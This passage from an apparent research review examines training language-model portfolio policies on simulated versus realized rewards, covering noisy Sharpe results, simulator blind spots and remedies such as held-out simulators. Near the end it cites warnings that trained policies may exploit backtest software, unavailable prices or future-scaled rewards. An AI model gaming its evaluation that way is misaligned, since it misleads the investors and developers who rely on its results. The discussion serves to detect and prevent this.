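|---|---|---|
| Realized rewards | 0.46 | 38% |
| Simulated rewards, real next state | 0.51 | 18% |
| Same, with extra penalties | 0.65 | 18% |
| Same, with the simulated next state mixed in | 0.81 | 18% |

The smaller falls came from the switch to simulated rewards. Adding the simulated next state raised the Sharpe ratio but did not reduce the falls further. The middle half of the Sharpe ratios ran from 0.57 to 0.81 without the simulated next state and from 0.64 to 0.97 with it, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

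The choice of β gives another reason for caution. On the high-volatility lists, the median Sharpe ratio was 0.74 with β = 0, 0.53 with 0.25, 0.78 with 0.5, 0.52 with 0.75 and 0.56 with 1. A trade-off between two errors should produce one smooth peak, so swings of about 0.25 between neighbouring settings suggest a lot of noise in the training or the data. β = 0.5 did best in all four groups, but these figures come from the test years and would overstate performance if they influenced the choice of 0.5.

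### No credit for information outside the simulator

A policy trained on simulated rewards learns to choose the portfolio that scores highest under its simulator. If the simulator doesn't account for some information in the prompt, training doesn't reward the policy for using it.

Suppose half of all months follow good economic news and half follow bad news. Stocks beat cash by an average of 2% a month after good news and trail it by an average of 1% after bad news. A simulator that ignores the news gives stocks an average excess return of 0.5% every month. One policy holds 80% in stocks after good news and 30% after bad news, and another always holds 80%. The policy that uses the news earns an average of 0.65% a month above cash, compared with 0.40% for the other. On the simulator, it scores only 0.28% while the other still scores 0.40%, because the simulator gives stocks the same average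 return after either kind of news. A language model trained on these scores would learn to ignore the news.

Realized returns would reward the policy that reads the news, but with a monthly standard deviation of 5.2 points, it would take about 12 years of monthly decisions to show the policy's advantage with 95% confidence. Ouyang and Lee's experiment suggests how noisy such evidence is. Their model's Sharpe ratio averaged 1.54 with news and 1.48 without it, and almost all of the difference came from 2025.

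### Remedies and the tests behind them

None of these studies trained a language model on simulated portfolio returns. The closest is *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which trained a Qwen model to run a simulated business that orders perishable stock. Training compared several continuations from the same saved situation. In sealed tests, the trained model's profit improved by $1,489 (standard error $1,133), but it still lost money on average. It lost more than $10,000 in one in twelve quarters, down from three in twelve before training. The result is weak evidence about markets, where nobody can build a simulator from known business rules.

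The most direct way to give a policy credit for information is to include that information in the scenarios, as long as it was available on the decision date. Bendatu and Lu do this with economic conditions. Their results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of including those conditions, because the policy trained on resampled returns also lacked the stress multiplier. Conditioning on the past is least useful when something new happens. In March 2020, no group of past shocks matched, so the simulator fell back on resampling similar days from history.

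Using several simulators helps to the extent that their errors differ. If the means of four simulators each have a standard error of 3.3 points and their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might when all four simulators use the same history, the average still has a standard error of 3.2 points. Using several simulators helps more with the peculiarities of one method, such as the forced price targets that rewarded constant rebalancing in the nine simulated futures. Schmid and Oeltz trained a hedging network on several pricing models, but neither Bendatu and Lu nor the language-model studies did this for portfolios.

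Scoring each answer by its worst result across the simulators would stop a policy from gaining reward from an error in only one of them. But the most pessimistic simulator would then determine the score, which could keep a long-term saver mostly out of stocks. Training against the worst nearby market can have the same effect. None of these studies tested worst-case scoring on a language model that allocates money.

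A builder could instead keep one simulator out of training and use it only for the final grade. A large drop in the grade would show that the policy depends on something that differs between the two simulators, but it wouldn't show which simulator is wrong. Cetingoz and Lehalle's five-day long-short strategy failed on generated paths but did well on resampled paths and on later real returns, so rejecting it for its results on the generated paths might have been a mistake. Fitting the two simulators to separate years would also avoid the average overstatement of k/(γn) described in the previous section. None of these studies trained a portfolio policy on one simulator and tested it on another.

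Of these checks, only testing on later real returns has been applied to the language models, and those models had learned from realized rewards. Such a test can still contain errors if it uses the same trading software as the training. Zhu and Cai warn that policies can learn to trade at prices that wouldn't have been available in time, or to exploit rewards scaled with future data. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, also lists exploiting backtest software and cost models among the main risks.

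Bendatu and Lu compared their policy's average daily return in the scenarios with its average on real prices. The median gap was 0.0001, or about 2.5 percentage points a year if the figures are fractions of the portfolio's value. But at a volatility of about 17%, an average annual return measured over four years has a standard error of more than 8 points. Later returns can therefore expose a policy that has badly exploited its simulator, but if the simulator's mean is 3 points too high and the policy holds too much in stocks as a result, they are unlikely to reveal it.
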